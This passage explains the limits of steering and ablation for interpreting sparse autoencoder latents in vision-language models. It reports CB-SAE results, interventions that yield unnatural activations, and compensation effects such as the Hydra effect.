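where $d_j$ is the latent's concept vector. Setting $c_j'$ to zero gives an ablation. One can also multiply the score by a constant, but *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that this can't introduce a concept whose score is zero. To make a model describe bread in a white image, one has to set the score to a chosen value.

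A latent with a clear meaning may still be useless for steering. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the interpretability and steerability of all 65,536 latents of an autoencoder trained on CLIP's image encoder. They measured interpretability with CLIP-Dissect, which compares a latent's activations over a collection of images with CLIP's similarity scores for each concept on a list, and names the latent after the best match. The strength of that match is the interpretability score.

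The steerability test is adapted from the one-word test of Pach and colleagues, using a white image and setting each latent to 50. The steerability score is the cosine similarity between the text embeddings of LLaVA's one-word answer and the latent's name.

Only 19% of the latents scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, while 36% scored below average on both. Another 20% were interpretable but hard to steer with, and 25% were steerable but hard to interpret. The average is an arbitrary cutoff. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead counted a latent as steerable if it beat the average for CLIP's own units, the share that passed both tests rose to 29%. The steerability score also depends on the name CLIP-Dissect gives each latent. If the name is wrong, a latent that reliably makes LLaVA write "bread" still gets a low score.

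Many concepts had no latent. The autoencoder covered 96% of a standard list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 73% and 55% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, its training dataset. The real gaps may be smaller, because each latent gets only one name and a concept counts as missing if a near-synonym always fits better.

The proposed remedy, CB-SAE, keeps about 30,000 latents with the highest combined scores and adds a concept layer with one unit for each missing concept. These units are trained to match CLIP's similarity scores and to help reconstruct the activations. The decoder is also trained to keep the concepts readable from the reconstruction.

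Across two versions of LLaVA and an image generator, interpretability rose by an average of 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%, both in relative terms. The interpretability figure averages the CLIP-Dissect score and the monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues. The steerability figure averages two versions of the steering test, one with all other latents set to zero and the other with them set to their values for a white image. For the image generator, Kulkarni and colleagues compared the steered pictures with the latent's top images, and steerability rose by only 2.1%.

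The results for LLaVA-1.5 show where the gains came from:

| Latents | CLIP-Dissect score | Steerability, others at zero | Steerability, others as for a white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| CB-SAE (kept and new) | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

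The kept latents alone score almost the same as the full CB-SAE, so most of the improvement comes from discarding latents that did badly on these measures, which raises the average without making any latent better. The new units are easy to interpret, as expected after training them to imitate CLIP, but they steer slightly less well than the kept latents. Their main benefit is letting users add concepts the autoencoder missed.

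### Activations that no image would produce

An edited activation may be unlike anything the model computes for a real image. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle although both sources were natural. They also measured three common kinds of intervention, including adding mean differences and replacing activations with autoencoder reconstructions, and found that all three moved activations away from the natural distribution.

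This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But the edit may activate a part of the network that is inactive for natural inputs and happens to produce the expected answer. The result would then seem to confirm the hypothesis for the wrong reason. Abductive explanations are especially vulnerable to this problem because they require erasing nearly the whole vocabulary at once.

A common precaution is to replace activations with an average instead of zero. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) replaces an object's visual tokens with the mean of all the visual tokens in the same image, to keep the edited tokens realistic. But an average can still be unrealistic. For example, if natural activations lay on the edge of a circle, their mean could be at the centre, where there are no natural activations.

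Steering also shows only what a latent can make the model write. To find out whether LLaVA normally relies on a "bread" latent, researchers would have to ablate it on photographs of bread and see whether the word becomes less likely. A latent's effect depends on the model that receives it. For 1,329 concepts that Kulkarni and colleagues could steer in both LLaVA and the image generator, the two steerability scores correlated at only 0.06, although the two systems also use different versions and layers of CLIP.

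Steering can fail even with latents that the model normally uses together. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found two sets of latents that were almost always active at the same time, but raising both at once made the model fail. Their average effects on the activation pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.33.

### Other parts of the network can compensate

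An ablation with no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the concept, because other parts of the model may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer increased its effect and made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) observed such compensation in several families of language models. It was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the effect that was removed.

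The information may also be present in several places. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied latents that helped GPT-2, an older language model, choose the correct one of two names. Before any ablation, the correct name led by an average of 3.71 logits over all prompts. Ablating a single latent reduced this lead by an average of 0.67 logits on the prompts where that latent's name was correct. Even after fifteen latents were removed, the model chose correctly on 98% of the prompts.

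Ablating groups helps reveal such backups. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type from MambaVision, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from removing each block alone. Shuffled edits of the same size compounded much less, so the size of the combined edit explains only part of this increase. For concepts, the analyst would ablate "stripes" together with any latents that might replace it. But ablating each additional latent moves the activation further from anything a real image would produce, so the group should include only "stripes" and its suspected backups.
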